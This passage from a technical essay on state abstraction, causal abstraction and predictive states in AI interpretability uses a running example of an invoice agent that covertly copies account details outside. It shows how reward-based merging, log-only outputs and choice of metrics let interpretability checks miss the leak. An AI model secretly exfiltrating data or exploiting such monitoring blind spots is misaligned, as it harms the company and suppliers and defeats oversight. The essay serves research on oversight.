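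Similar values don't yet guarantee that an agent which plans in the merged problem will do well in the real one. Abel, Hershkowitz and Littman (2016), in *Near Optimal Behavior via Approximate State Abstraction*, supply that guarantee. Suppose states merge only if their Q* values differ by at most ε for every action, and let V be the value of following the merged problem's best policy in the original problem. Then from every state

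V* − V ≤ 2ε / (1 − γ)².

The proof has three steps. Errors from merging accumulate over future steps, so each action's value in the merged problem is off by at most ε / (1 − γ). The action that looks best can therefore be worse than the true best action by up to twice that amount. The agent may repeat such a mistake at every step, which gives the bound its second factor of 1 / (1 − γ).

With ε = 0.01 and γ = 0.9, the loss is at most 2, where the highest possible total is 10. With the same ε and γ = 0.99, the bound is 200 and the highest possible total is 100, so the bound is uninformative. Tasks in which distant rewards matter more therefore need a much smaller ε when merging states.

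Abel and colleagues also bound the loss when states merge because their rewards and transition probabilities are each within ε. That bound is 2ε(1 + γ(|S| − 1)) / (1 − γ)³, where |S| is the number of states. For 500 states, ε = 0.01 and γ = 0.9, the bound is about 9,000, although the largest possible loss is 10. Merging by the full model is the strictest of the five levels when the match is exact, but when the match is approximate its guarantee is much weaker than the one for merging by Q*, because small errors in hundreds of transition probabilities can add up. These bounds describe worst cases. On a five-by-five grid, Ferns and colleagues found that their own bounds followed the shape of the actual error closely, though they grew looser as γ rose.

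### A leak that costs nothing

In all of these results, loss means lost reward. Suppose the invoice agent now has a third action, approve and copy, which earns the same reward as a plain approval. The state also gains a bit, k, which records whether the agent has already copied account details to the outside address. Copying sets k to 1 permanently. The bit affects neither the rewards nor which invoices arrive. There are now eight states.

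Each of the three actions earns the same reward in two states that differ only in k. The next invoice is equally likely to be any of the four kinds, so if we pair up the states that agree on a and b, both states lead to each pair with probability ¼. Both of Givan, Dean and Greig's conditions therefore hold, and the eight states merge into four with no loss of value. An agent that makes the right decisions earns 15 on average whether it never copies anything or copies details with every approval, so a planner working with the four merged states has no reason to prefer either behaviour. Moving to another of the five levels doesn't help, since the full model is already the strictest.

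The description of the kitchen would still leave out the wallpaper if the robot soaked it while washing up. Under the two conditions, a difference matters only if it affects reward, now or later, so damage that carries no penalty in the reward can be left out just as decoration can.

Redecoration differs from the leak, however. Luo, Ni and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Behavioral Metric Learning*, model distractions as a part of the state that doesn't affect reward and changes regardless of what the agent does. New wallpaper fits that description, but k doesn't, because the agent's actions set it. An abstraction that kept everything the agent can influence would keep k, but it would also keep the position of every chair the robot nudges, and so lose much of the simplification.

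The more direct remedy is to penalise the leak. Suppose the agent loses half a point on every invoice it handles while k = 1. States that differ only in k then have different rewards, so all eight states separate. An agent that copies details on its first invoice loses 0.5 on each later one, a discounted total of 4.5 out of its 15. Any penalty above zero restores the eight classes under the exact conditions.

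The company could deter the agent just as well by instead fining each act of copying, but then states with k = 0 and k = 1 would again have identical rewards and would merge. A planner doesn't need to know that a leak happened last month if the leak won't affect future rewards, but the company might need to know in order to warn its suppliers.

The size of the charge also matters when merging is approximate. At 0.001 points per invoice, two states that differ only in k have action values at most 0.01 apart, so a method with ε = 0.01 may merge them again. The resulting loss is tiny, as the theory predicts, but only when measured in points.

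Someone who holds this view can blame the reward rather than the theory. If the company had penalised leaks in proportion to their harm, the task's own classes would have kept them distinct. That is true, but whoever writes the reward has to think of the leak before the theory can preserve it. Mahadevan (2026), in *Universal Decision Learners*, proves a general version of this dependence. Once someone has fixed what counts as the value or behaviour of a state, the coarsest quotient that preserves it (where one exists) keeps exactly the distinctions that make a difference to it. Other abstractions preserve a safety condition instead of a reward, so the distinctions they keep depend, in effect, on possible harm.

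### Learning the classes from data

An agent that works from camera images or logs has no table of rewards and probabilities to check. Instead, a neural network called an encoder turns each observation into a list of numbers, its code, and training shapes the codes. *Task-Aware Exploration via a Predictive Bisimulation Metric* (2026) describes a common approach, in which training adjusts the encoder φ to minimize the average of

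(‖φ(s) − φ(t)‖ − d(s, t))²

over pairs of states, so that distances between codes match bisimulation distances. The version of d that these methods use usually compares states only under the agent's current policy. For two states that differ only in k, the exact metric sets the target at zero, so training on it would push "copied" and "not yet copied" towards the same code.

Another approach, self-prediction, trains the encoder together with a second network that predicts the next code from the present code and the action, without computing distances. Zhang, Luo and Baltieri (2026), in *Compositional Behavioral Semantics for State Abstraction in Reinforcement Learning*, explain why this can lead to the same classes. They call an encoder a *homomorphism* if there is a smaller system on the codes such that taking a step in the original system and then encoding the result gives the same probabilities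 as encoding first and then taking the step in the smaller system. The two systems must also agree on what the agent observes, including the reward.

They prove that the map from states to classes is a homomorphism exactly when the classes come from a bisimulation. The smaller system has only the code, so it must give two states that share a code the same reward and the same chance of each next code. These are the two conditions from 2003. Conversely, if the conditions hold, the reward and the chance of each next code are the same for every state in a class, so the smaller system is well defined. Therefore, if an encoder's codes are enough to predict the reward and the distribution of the next code perfectly, the encoder has merged only bisimilar states. Predicting the reward is essential, because an encoder that gives every state the same code can predict its next code without error.

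This result is less strict about k than the metric is. Under self-prediction, a code passes if it contains a and b, whether or not it also contains k. Someone who trains an encoder this way therefore can't tell from the objective alone whether the leak, k, is still in the code.

Luo and colleagues tested how well learned representations filter out distractions in practice. They compared five methods based on behavioural distances with two that learn no distance, across 370 configurations of simulated control tasks with random noise or distracting backgrounds. To measure filtering, they took the average distance between codes for the same task state with different noise (call it Pos) and the average distance between codes for randomly chosen observations (Neg). Their denoising factor is

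(Neg − Pos) / (Neg + Pos),

which reaches its maximum of 1 when noise has no effect on the code.

Learned distances contributed little on their own. An encoder trained only to match distances filtered out some noise, but less than one trained only on self-prediction. SimSR, the most successful distance method on tasks with numerical inputs, owed much of its success to an additional self-prediction term. DeepMDP, which predicts codes and rewards and learns no distances, roughly matched SimSR once the researchers added a standard normalization step. On one hard task, the step raised DeepMDP's score from 168 to 926 out of 1,000, while SimSR scored 917 with the same step. The exact bisimulation metric would filter out these distractions perfectly, but it is so hard to estimate that all five methods use substitutes, which lose most of that guarantee.

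These tests are better at showing that an encoder drops what it should than that it keeps what it should. If noise has no effect on the code, Pos is zero and the factor equals 1 as long as the codes vary at all, even if the encoder has also merged half of the states that matter. The agent's score would reveal this merging, but only where it lowers reward. All of the distractions, such as random noise or a background video, also came from outside the agent and were not side effects of its own actions, so we can't tell from the results what these encoders do with something like k.

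Rosas (2026), in *Adaptive state-action abstractions via rate-distortion*, makes the level of detail adjustable. He shows that the error in an agent's value estimates is at most

(learning error + abstraction error) / (1 − γ),

where the first term measures how well the agent has solved the simplified problem and the second how much the simplification distorts the real one. His rule is to start coarse and refine once the learning error has fallen to the size of the abstraction error, since further practice at that resolution gains little. To produce the abstractions, he borrows from the theory of lossy compression. The method trades the number of bits the code keeps about states and actions against β times the average distortion, so a larger β gives finer abstractions. In small benchmark problems, agents performed almost optimally after discarding much of the information.

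If distortion is the bisimulation distance, raising β never brings k back. Suppose k is 0 half the time and is unrelated to a and b. Keeping it would then take one bit without reducing distortion. Rosas also describes a stricter distortion that accounts for every possible assignment of bounded values to states. That distortion would keep k, since under some assignments a state's value depends on leaks, but it would also keep the wallpaper. To keep k and drop the wallpaper, someone has to decide which purposes beyond the original task the abstraction should serve.

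Even with a well-chosen reward, the resulting classes simplify the task, and a particular agent need not decide according to them. An agent might copy details with its first approval and never again. Its choice would then depend on k, so no rule over the four merged states could describe it. Described only by those states, the same invoice would get a copy one day and a plain approval the next, for no apparent reason. To learn whether a network bases its decisions on a and b, on k, or on something else, one has to examine the network itself.

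## The view that interventions decide: causal abstraction

On the third view, an explanation is faithful when changing a variable in the simple model and changing its counterpart in the network have matching effects. The explanation must include any difference that alters the result of such a change, but it can leave out the rest.

Causal abstraction requires more than matching outputs. Someone who sees only that the sums are correct can't tell in what order the adding network from the Stanford post performs its steps, but might find out by overwriting an intermediate result.

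### Models that say what would happen

A *structural causal model* consists of variables, the values each can take, and one equation per variable that computes its value from the others. For the invoice network the equations are:

- V = 1 if a = 1 and b = 0, otherwise V = 0;
- output = reject if V = 1, approve if V = 0 and c = 0, approve and copy if V = 0 and c = 1.

V stands for "high amount and unknown supplier". The network's hidden state (its internal numbers halfway through the computation) holds V and c. The researcher's rule is a smaller model with the same V and a simpler last equation: reject if V = 1, otherwise approve.

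An *intervention* replaces one or more equations with constants. The network normally approves invoice 001 (low amount, unknown supplier, code present) while copying the details out. If we set V to 1, the network rejects the invoice. The amount stays low, because an intervention affects only what comes after the variable it sets.

Rubenstein, Weichwald and colleagues (2017), in *Causal Consistency of Structural Equation Models*, worked out when two such models give consistent accounts of one system. Call the detailed model L and the simple one H. A function τ, the state map, translates each state of L into a state of H, and a function ω translates each allowed intervention on L into one on H. H is an *exact transformation* of L if, for every allowed intervention i,

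τ(Run(L_i)) = Run(H_ω(i)).

L_i is the detailed model after the intervention, and Run gives the resulting values of all its variables. (If outside factors vary at random, both sides are probability distributions.) On the left, we intervene on the detailed model and then simplify the result, which must match what we get on the right by simplifying the intervention and carrying it out in the simple model. For a heated gas, changing the motion of every molecule and then computing temperature and pressure must give the same values as working with temperature and pressure directly.

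Rubenstein and colleagues also require every intervention on H to have at least one counterpart on L, so that somebody could make each change in the simple model. And if one intervention on L extends another, its translation must extend the other's translation. Without that rule, leaving the detailed system alone could correspond to intervening on the simple model.

### Why total cholesterol fails

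Researchers once treated total cholesterol as a cause of heart disease, but experiments that changed it through diet reached opposite conclusions. Total cholesterol is the sum of LDL and HDL. According to the consensus that Rubenstein and colleagues cite, LDL raises the risk of heart disease and HDL lowers it.

Suppose a patient has 130 units of LDL and 50 of HDL. To keep the arithmetic simple, let the risk score be LDL minus HDL, which is 80. One diet adds 20 units of LDL and another adds 20 units of HDL. Both raise total cholesterol from 180 to 200, but the first raises the risk score to 100 and the second lowers it to 60. A model that contains only total cholesterol and risk predicts a single risk score when total cholesterol is set to 200, so it must be wrong about at least one diet.

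Whether total cholesterol fails as a variable depends on which interventions and which outcome the observer considers. If every available diet changed only LDL, this patient's risk score would always equal total cholesterol minus 100, and the simple model would work. The explainer *But Where do the Variables of my Causal Model come from?* points out that total cholesterol might also be a good variable for some other disease that depends only on the sum. *Comparing Causal Frameworks* (2023) similarly requires that merged levels of a treatment lead to the same outcomes.

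Rubenstein and colleagues acknowledge this dependence. They include the set of allowed interventions in the definition of a model, warn that their own examples would no longer hold with a larger set, and write that there is "no such thing as a 'correct' model".

### Closing the loopholes

Exact transformation is too easy to satisfy. In *Abstracting Causal Models*, Beckers and Halpern show that two unrelated models can be exact transformations of each other. For example, an invoice checker might only ever receive one invoice, and a thermostat might be in a room that never changes temperature. If the only allowed intervention is to do nothing, each has a single state, and a map between those two states meets the condition. Beckers and Halpern therefore require the match to hold for every probability distribution over outside factors.

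That repair leaves another gap. In one of their models, X₂ copies X₁. In a second, the two variables are independent. Suppose the observer can set only X₁ in the first model and can only set both variables to the same value in the second. The two models then match under all allowed interventions, although X₁ drives X₂ only in the first. This match depends on pairing "set X₁" with "set both", so Beckers and Halpern derive the pairing, ω, from the state map instead of letting the observer choose it freely. They also require every state of the simple model to correspond to some detailed state, so that the simple model can't contain possibilities the detailed one lacks.

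The strictest notion in their sequence is *constructive abstraction*. Each variable of the simple model gets its own group of detailed variables, no two groups overlap, and any left over are ignored. Every intervention on the simple model must have a counterpart in the detailed model. *Causal and Compositional Abstraction* (2026) calls this perhaps the paradigmatic kind of causal abstraction and finds it particularly useful for AI models.

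These repairs limit the observer's freedom but don't remove it. Beckers and Halpern describe the allowed interventions as those "we care about for some reason or other". In one of their examples, kinetic and potential energy summarise a falling object's velocity, height and mass. Changing only the mass shifts both energies by amounts that depend on velocity and height, so it has no consistent counterpart in the energy model. Beckers and Halpern exclude this intervention, and the energy model then qualifies as an abstraction, though not a constructive one.

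### Which values may merge

In *Causal Abstraction*, Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues describe algorithms as simplifications of networks. They break every constructive abstraction into three operations: dropping some variables, combining others into groups, and merging values within each group. They illustrate this with a small network that finds the larger of two positive numbers, x₁ and x₂. It computes x₁ − x₂ and x₂ − x₁, replaces any negative result with zero, adds both results to x₁ + x₂, and halves the total. For 7 and 3, it outputs half of 4 + 0 + 10, which is 7.

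To simplify the algorithm, they then remove the sum as a separate variable, combine the two differences into one variable, and merge that variable's values until only one bit is left, which indicates whether x₁ is at least as large as x₂. The final algorithm outputs x₁ if the bit is 1 and x₂ if it is 0.

The algorithm is right for every pair of inputs, so an observer who changes only the inputs would never notice that it goes wrong when the middle variable is changed. Suppose we replace the network's differences (4, 0) with (1, 0), the values it computes for 5 and 4, while it processes 7 and 3. The bit is 1 in both cases, so the algorithm still predicts 7, but the network outputs half of 1 + 0 + 10, which is 5.5. The differences 4 and 1 have different effects on the output, just as the two diets have different effects on risk. Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues present the result as a constructive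 abstraction, but the last merge doesn't meet their definition, which covers changes to the middle variable.

*Causal Abstractions, Categorically Unified* (Englberger and Dhami, 2025) distinguishes merging values that have the same effect on what comes later from merging values that respond alike to what came before. In its example, advertisements influence 100 voters. The second kind of merging can group voters with different initial leanings and keep only the group's total, provided the total captures everything the advertisements changed.

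In the invoice network, the two kinds of approval have the same effect on the log, so an observer who looks only at later effects may merge them. But an observer who merges by response must keep them separate as long as c stays in the model, because c determines which kind occurs.

### Swapping a hidden value

If we set hidden numbers to arbitrary values, a network may end up in states that it never reaches by itself. An *interchange intervention* instead borrows values that the network computes on another input:

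1. Run the network on a source input and record the part of its hidden state that supposedly holds the variable.
2. Run it on a base input, overwrite that part with the recorded values, and let the computation finish.
3. Make the same swap in the algorithm, giving its variable the value it has on the source input.
4. Compare the two outputs.

Geiger, Lu and colleagues (2021), in *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks*, explain the method with a network that adds three numbers, x, y and z. Suppose the hypothesis is that one location in the network holds x + y. If so, running the network on the base input (1, 2, 3) while replacing the value at that location with its value from the source input (4, 5, 6) should give 4 + 5 + 3 = 12. But a network that stored y + z there would also give 12, from 1 + 5 + 6. A source of (4, 5, 9) separates the two, since the first network gives 12 and the second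 15. Their criterion requires agreement on all ordered pairs of inputs, of which there are a million when each number is a single digit.

*Interchange intervention accuracy* is the share of swaps after which the network gives the output that the algorithm predicts. We can compute it by hand for the invoice network, because eight possible base invoices and eight possible sources make only 64 ordered pairs. For each pair, we replace V with its value on the source and keep c at its value on the base.

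If the only outputs are "approve" and "reject", the researcher's rule scores 64/64. The network rejects whenever the new V is 1 and approves whenever it is 0, as the rule predicts.

If copying counts as a separate output, the network and the rule disagree whenever the new V is 0 and the base invoice carries the code. V is 0 on six of the eight sources and c is 1 on four of the eight bases, so 6 × 4 = 24 of the 64 pairs fail and the score is 40/64.

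This equals the rule's score of 5/8 when we compared outputs on undisturbed runs. V and c vary independently across the eight invoices, so swapping V leaves the frequency of copying unchanged. For this leak, the causal test finds the same error as the simple comparison, and it does so only when the observer counts the same outputs.

The perfect score also doesn't show where V is, because the researcher gets the same scores, 64/64 and 40/64, by treating the entire hidden state as V and swapping both parts together.

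Swapping c alone starts or stops the copying in 24 of the 64 pairs but never changes the log entry. Geiger, Lu and colleagues prefer interventions to trained probes partly because a probe can detect information that has no causal role in a network's output. An overseer with only the log would conclude that c is such information.

### How faithful is faithful enough

Few explanations match a trained network perfectly, so Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues define *graded faithfulness*. It uses a score for how similar two results are, a probability distribution over interventions, and a statistic, such as the average, that combines the scores into one number. A cutoff then determines what counts as an approximate abstraction. For example, interchange intervention accuracy scores matching outputs as 1 and all others as 0, then averages the scores.

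The network and the rule are the same in every row of this table. In every row after the first, copying counts as a separate output.

| What the observer chooses | Score for the rule |
|---|---|
| Merge "approve and copy" with "approve" | 64/64 |
| Keep them separate and weight all pairs equally | 40/64 |
| Use only sources on which V = 1 | 16/16 |
| Draw base invoices from traffic in which one in a thousand carries the code | at least 99.9% |
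| Give half credit when both outputs are some kind of approval | 52/64 |
| Report the worst pair instead of the average | 0 |

The third row restricts the interventions. Setting V to 1 makes the network reject, which also prevents copying, so these swaps can't reveal the leak. The last row resembles the earlier definition in *Approximate Causal Abstraction* (2019), which measures the largest distance over interventions. That distance still depends on how the observer measures differences between the simple model's states.

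Whether the rule passes also depends on the cutoff. Its score of 40/64, or 0.625, would pass at 0.6 and fail at 0.9. Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues say that the right metric depends on the situation, and that safety may require a perfectly faithful interpretation on some inputs while others matter less. Someone still has to identify those inputs, which in the invoice example are the invoices with the code.

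### Searching for the variable

In trained networks, a variable such as V rarely has neurons to itself. Suppose the invoice network stores its hidden state as two numbers:

h₁ = 0.8V − 0.6c and h₂ = 0.6V + 0.8c.

On base invoice 001 the hidden state is (−0.6, 0.8), and on source invoice 100 it is (0.8, 0.6). Swapping only h₁ gives (0.8, 0.8), a state the network does not produce on any invoice. But V equals 0.8h₁ + 0.6h₂ and c equals −0.6h₁ + 0.8h₂, so rotating the axes separates V and c.

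*Distributed alignment search*, which *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (2023) introduced, looks for such a rotation automatically. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) describes the general strategy as "what-then-where", because the researcher first proposes an algorithm and then looks for its variables in the network. The search works as follows:

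1. The researcher chooses a layer of the network and a number of dimensions for each variable, here one dimension for V.
2. The method starts with some rotation and applies it to the hidden states from a base and a source input.
3. It replaces the base's coordinate for V with the source's, and rotates the result back.
4. The network finishes its computation from the altered state, and the method compares the output with the algorithm's prediction.
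5. Gradient descent, which makes many small adjustments that each reduce the error, improves the rotation over many pairs. The network's own weights stay fixed.
6. The researcher measures interchange intervention accuracy, preferably on pairs that the search has not used.

With the correct rotation, the base state becomes (0, 1) and the source state (1, 0), where the first coordinate is V and the second is c. The swap gives (1, 1), which rotates back to (0.2, 1.4). The network has this state on invoice 101, and it rejects, as the rule predicts.

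The rotation is the *alignment map*, the function that specifies which parts of the network's activations represent which variable. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) gives a more general form, an invertible function that assigns each variable its own subspace and puts everything else into an "extra" subspace, which the paper describes as functionally irrelevant activity. For the invoice network with log outputs, the search can put c in the extra subspace, although c controls the leak.

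If copying counts as part of the behaviour, no alignment map can make the short rule fit the network perfectly. Eight of the 64 pairs match an invoice with itself, so the swap changes nothing inside the network. On three of those invoices the network copies the details out, which the short rule doesn't predict, so no search can score above 61/64.

Researchers trained a network to judge whether two pairs of objects show the same relation. The answer is yes if the objects match in both pairs or in neither. An obvious algorithm compares the objects in each pair and then compares the two results. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (Geiger, Harding and Icard, 2025) reports that attempts to map this algorithm's intermediate variables to sets of neurons failed, but that rotating the hidden layer revealed them.

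The 2023 experiments found perfect alignments for equality and for lexical entailment, where one word implies another, as "dog" implies "animal". The researchers could break the entailment representation down into representations of the individual words, but the equality representation did not break down this way. A perfect score for a variable may therefore not show whether the network stores that variable as a unit or assembles it from finer parts.

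The original method also required researchers to search by hand for the number of dimensions. *Interpretability at Scale* (2023) lets the method learn this number along with the rotation, but researchers still supply the algorithm and the outputs to compare.

### Is choosing a level a weakness?

Having so many choices can make it seem that the observer decides the result in advance. Proponents reply that scientists normally choose a level of description, as when a theory of gases uses temperature and pressure instead of the paths of individual molecules. Geiger, Harding and Icard argue that good explanations suit the goals and limits of the people who use them. A causal explanation should help those people control a system and work out what it would do if something were different.

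Once the observer has fixed the level, experiments can refute a claim made at that level. Suppose the claim is that the invoice network rejects every high amount. Swapping the network's V shows that this is wrong, even to an observer who has only the log. On the two sources with a high amount and a known supplier, the rule predicts rejection but the network approves, so the rule fails in 2 × 8 = 16 of the 64 pairs and scores 48/64. Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues add that researchers can measure and change every part of a network exactly, which nobody can do with a brain or an economy.

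Geiger, Lu and colleagues trained two networks to judge how pairs of sentences such as "every baker eats no bread" relate logically. One, based on the language model BERT, reached 88% accuracy, and an older kind of network reached 46%. They then used such a test to look in both networks for a tree-shaped algorithm that solves the task step by step. The BERT network partly matched the algorithm, but the hypothesis failed for the older network, which showed no such structure. The comparison would be more informative if both networks had learned the task, since a network that mostly fails could hardly be running an algorithm that solves it.

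The reply rebuts the charge that anything goes, but only for claims at the chosen level. None of the 64 swaps can count against the researcher's rule as long as the outputs are "approve" and "reject". A critic who suspects a leak has to change the outputs first, and the theory gives no criterion for when to do that.

The state map causes a further difficulty. Geiger, Harding and Icard describe a circuit that makes one comparison and computes the final answer directly from the inputs, without a separate second comparison. An observer can still work out the second comparison's result from the first and the final answer. If the class of translations is liberal enough, the circuit therefore counts as running the algorithm with two comparisons, even though setting the second comparison's result requires rewriting parts of the circuit. Geiger, Harding and Icard accept this and hold that implementation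 is always relative to a class of translations, although a proof they discuss shows that with no limit on the class, nearly any network that solves a task implements any algorithm for it.

They don't conclude that all such implementations explain equally well, because a good explanation should also predict what the system does on new inputs. A child who really compares the relations within two pairs should be able to do so with arrows as well as with faces. They cite work on language models that judge whether a price lies between two numbers. Finding the relevant variables inside the model helped researchers predict how it would behave on variants of the task, which might, for example, quote the price in Turkish lira.

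Requiring prediction as well is sensible, because it would rule out an algorithm that works only on the inputs used to find it. But the researcher's rule would still pass when stated in the log's terms, because it correctly predicts every future log entry.

Geiger, Harding and Icard also consider networks that deviate slightly from a simple algorithm. A more complicated algorithm could include the deviations, but the simpler one may explain more if the surrounding system treats the deviations as errors and tends to correct them. This might justify describing an invoice checker as following the short rule despite occasional mistakes. The same reasoning doesn't justify treating the copying as a mistake, because the company never sees it and so never corrects it.

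On this account, an algorithm is likely to predict behaviour on new inputs only if the network encodes the algorithm's variables in a way native to how the network works. An observer who wants such predictions therefore needs both an alignment that passes the swaps and knowledge of how the network runs and learns.

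## The view that the system's own dynamics decide

The first three views all leave something for the observer to choose: the labels, the reward or the allowed interventions. On the fourth view, the way a system moves from state to state makes some coarse-grainings better than others, whoever is observing. A partition of the states is good if the present class is enough to predict the next one, because anyone can then run the merged system forward without going back to the individual states.

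Some physicists hold that entropy measures only how little an observer knows about a system's molecules. Shalizi and Moore reply in *What Is a Macrostate?* that, on this reading, an ice cube melts when somebody becomes ignorant enough of it, which is absurd.

In *Perspectives on Multi-Level Dynamics*, Atay, Banisch and colleagues (2016) call a set of classes a *level* if it has its own rule for moving from one class to the next. The codes of a homomorphism in reinforcement learning have such a rule.

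### Two ways to merge the weather

In a *Markov chain*, the probabilities for the next state depend only on the present state. Kemeny and Snell (1976) use the weather in the Land of Oz as an example.

| Today | Sun tomorrow | Rain tomorrow | Snow tomorrow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sun | 0 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Rain | 1/4 | 1/2 | 1/4 |
| Snow | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/2 |

A Markov chain is *lumpable* for a partition if all states in a class have the same probability of entering each class. This is Larsen and Skou's condition without the actions. *Nonequilibrium Statistical Mechanics* (2026) restates Kemeny and Snell's theorem that the merged process is a Markov chain from every starting distribution if and only if the partition meets this condition.

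Rain and snow can merge into one state, "bad", because a nice day follows each of them with probability 1/4. In the resulting two-state chain, a nice day always leads to a bad one, and a bad day leads to a nice one with probability 1/4.

A skier might prefer to merge sun and rain into "no snow". The merger fails because snow follows sun with probability 1/2 but follows rain with probability 1/4. On the first day without snow, sun and rain are equally likely, so the chance of snow tomorrow is 3/8. On the second such day, the chance of sun has fallen to 1/5, because sun never follows sun, and the chance of snow tomorrow is 3/10. Both days are recorded as "no snow", so the forecast depends on yesterday's entry as well as today's, even if the skier cares only about snow.

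Atay and colleagues use symmetry to find lumpable partitions. Swapping rain and snow leaves the Oz table unchanged, and much larger systems can have similar symmetries. In one of their models, two communities of 50 agents hold yes-or-no opinions, and agents influence one another more strongly within a community than across. The current total number of yeses isn't enough to predict the next total, but the pair of community totals is enough to predict the next pair. Tracking that pair reduces 2¹⁰⁰ states to 2,601. If all ties were equally strong, the overall total would be enough. Atay and colleagues expect such self-contained descriptions to be rare, since irregularities in a system usually destroy the symmetry.

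A partition can also work only from some starting points. In a three-state example from Kemeny and Snell, the second state never leads to the first, while the third does with probability 7/8, so merging the second and third breaks the rule. But if the process starts with the third state twice as likely as the second, that ratio persists, and the merged class always leads to the first state with probability 2/3 × 7/8 = 7/12. If the process starts in the third state for certain, the ratio does not hold, and the probability of moving from the merged class to the first state depends on earlier steps. Similarly, the current state in a simple description of an AI agent could be enough to predict the next one in tests that all begin the same way, but not when the agent starts somewhere unusual.

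Lumpability excludes many partitions but doesn't select one. Keeping all states separate always satisfies it, and so does merging them all. For the invoice agent, the three-state quotient that hides the leak satisfies lumpability. So does a partition that puts the copied approval and the fraud alert each in its own class and merges everything else, which hides whether the agent approved or rejected the other invoices.

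### Causal states

Computational mechanics, a theory of structure in random processes, does select one partition. It merges pasts, meaning the sequences of observations so far. Two pasts belong to the same *causal state* when

P(future | past) = P(future | past′) for every possible future.

Shalizi and Crutchfield (2001) prove in *Computational Mechanics* that no partition of pasts predicts the future better than the partition into causal states. A causal state gives the same probabilities for the future as the complete past does, and no summary of the past can predict better than the complete past.

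They also prove that any partition which predicts equally well must refine the causal states, apart from pasts that have probability zero. If a class in another partition mixed pasts from two causal states, its forecast would blend two different distributions, and the blend would be more uncertain than the two distributions are on average. The causal states are therefore the smallest optimal predictor. Their *statistical complexity*, −Σ p log₂ p over the probabilities p of the states, measures how much about the past an observer has to remember to predict as well as possible.

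We can work out the causal states for three observers of the weather in Oz.

| What the observer records | Causal states | Statistical complexity |
|---|---|---|
| Sun, rain or snow | 3, one for each kind of weather | 1.52 bits |
| Nice or bad | 2 | 0.72 bits |
| Snow or no snow | infinitely many, one for each number of days since snow | about 2.7 bits |

The skier records less than the first observer but has to remember more. The chance of sun is 1/2 on the first day without snow, then 1/5, then 2/7, and it never repeats before snow returns, so the skier has to keep all of these pasts distinct.

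*The Origins of Computational Mechanics* (2017) presents causal states as the way to describe a complex system's organisation objectively. The claim is somewhat persuasive, because two researchers with the same complete record must arrive at the same states, whatever they hoped to find.

### Natural latents

Two agents can make the same predictions while using different internal concepts. Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, ask when one agent can be sure that its concept translates into the other's. They call the agents Alice and Bob. Both assign the same probabilities to two observable things, X₁ and X₂, and each explains the connection between them with a hidden variable, or *latent*. Alice's latent is *natural* if it meets two conditions:

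1. Mediation: once we know the latent, X₁ and X₂ are independent.
2. Redundancy: X₁ alone determines the latent, and so does X₂ alone.

Temperature approximately meets both conditions for two distant parts of a gas in equilibrium. We can determine the temperature from either part, and once we know it, observing the molecules in one part gives us almost no further information about those in the other.

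If Alice's latent is natural, it is a function of any latent that Bob could use to explain the connection. By redundancy, X₁ and X₂ each determine Alice's latent. Bob's latent must account for everything they share, so it determines hers. Conversely, Bob might use X₁ or X₂ as his latent, so Alice can be sure that her latent is a function of his only if X₁ and X₂ each determine it, which is the redundancy condition. So any two natural latents for the same pair carry the same information.

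The result tolerates small errors. Suppose somebody flips a coin of unknown bias 1,000 times, and then another 1,000 times. Someone who has seen the second batch is uncertain about the majority result of the first by only 0.058 bits on average. Wentworth and Lorell's theorem then guarantees that the coin's bias determines that majority result to within about 0.12 bits.

Many systems have no natural latent. In Oz, no fact about today's weather can be determined with certainty from tomorrow's, yet the two are not independent, so no latent meets both conditions exactly. Redundancy also excludes facts that can be determined from only one of the variables. If X₁ is the invoice log and X₂ the traffic record, no natural latent can include whether the agent copied the details, because the log doesn't show whether it did.

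### What transformers learn

In *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024) looked for predictive states inside transformers, the kind of network behind most language models. They generated training data from hidden Markov models, in which a hidden chain emits a visible symbol at each step, and trained the networks only to predict the next symbol. The skier's log is data of this kind, with the weather hidden and "snow" or "no snow" visible.

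A *belief state* is the probability of each hidden state, given the symbols so far. For the skier, "sun 1/5, rain 4/5" is one. When a symbol x appears, an ideal observer updates the belief η to

η′(j) = Σ η(i) T(i, x, j) / Z, where the sum runs over all i.

T(i, x, j) is the probability that hidden state i emits x and moves to j, and Z makes the new probabilities add up to 1. Apart from temporary beliefs early in a sequence, these belief states correspond to the causal states of the process.

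For a process with three hidden states, the ideal belief states form a fractal when plotted in a triangle. Shai and colleagues recorded the 64 activations at the network's last layer, used linear regression to look for a flat projection that matched the beliefs, and found one that reproduced the fractal. The pattern emerged gradually during training, and it still appeared when they fitted the regression on 20% of the data and tested it on the rest. When they shuffled which belief belonged to which input, the projection collapsed to a point, so the regression could not have produced the fractal by itself.

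A second process emits two random bits and then a third bit that depends on both. It has 36 belief states, and many of them give the same prediction for the next symbol. The network still represented them differently. Distances between its internal representations closely followed distances between belief states (R² = 0.95), but only loosely followed distances between next-symbol predictions (R² = 0.31). The belief states appeared only in all layers taken together. A network that discarded a distinction because it made no difference to the next symbol would predict later symbols less well.

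This is the best evidence for the fourth view, since the networks were never given the hidden states. But the processes had only three to five hidden states, and Shai and colleagues didn't test whether the networks use the belief states they contain. Swapping the fitted coordinates between inputs, as in an interchange intervention, would be one way to find out. For natural language, Shai and colleagues expect the ideal beliefs to need more dimensions than a network has. A language model would then have to merge some of them, and which ones it merges is an open question.

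Wang (2026), in *Fiber Fingerprints of Hidden Learning-State Dynamics*, applies the idea of predictive states to training. The paper compares copies of a model that behave alike now but may respond differently to the same further training, for instance because the training program has stored different averages from earlier steps. Once someone specifies which future training runs and measurements count, there is a coarsest partition of the copies that predicts all their responses. Experiments on the language models Qwen2.5-7B and Mistral-7B supported the main claim, that present behaviour doesn't determine how a model will learn, but several stronger predictions failed or gave mixed results. In Mistral, whether a hidden difference showed up depended on the later training. An overseer who tests only present behaviour would therefore group together models that further training could distinguish.

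### Who chooses what to predict

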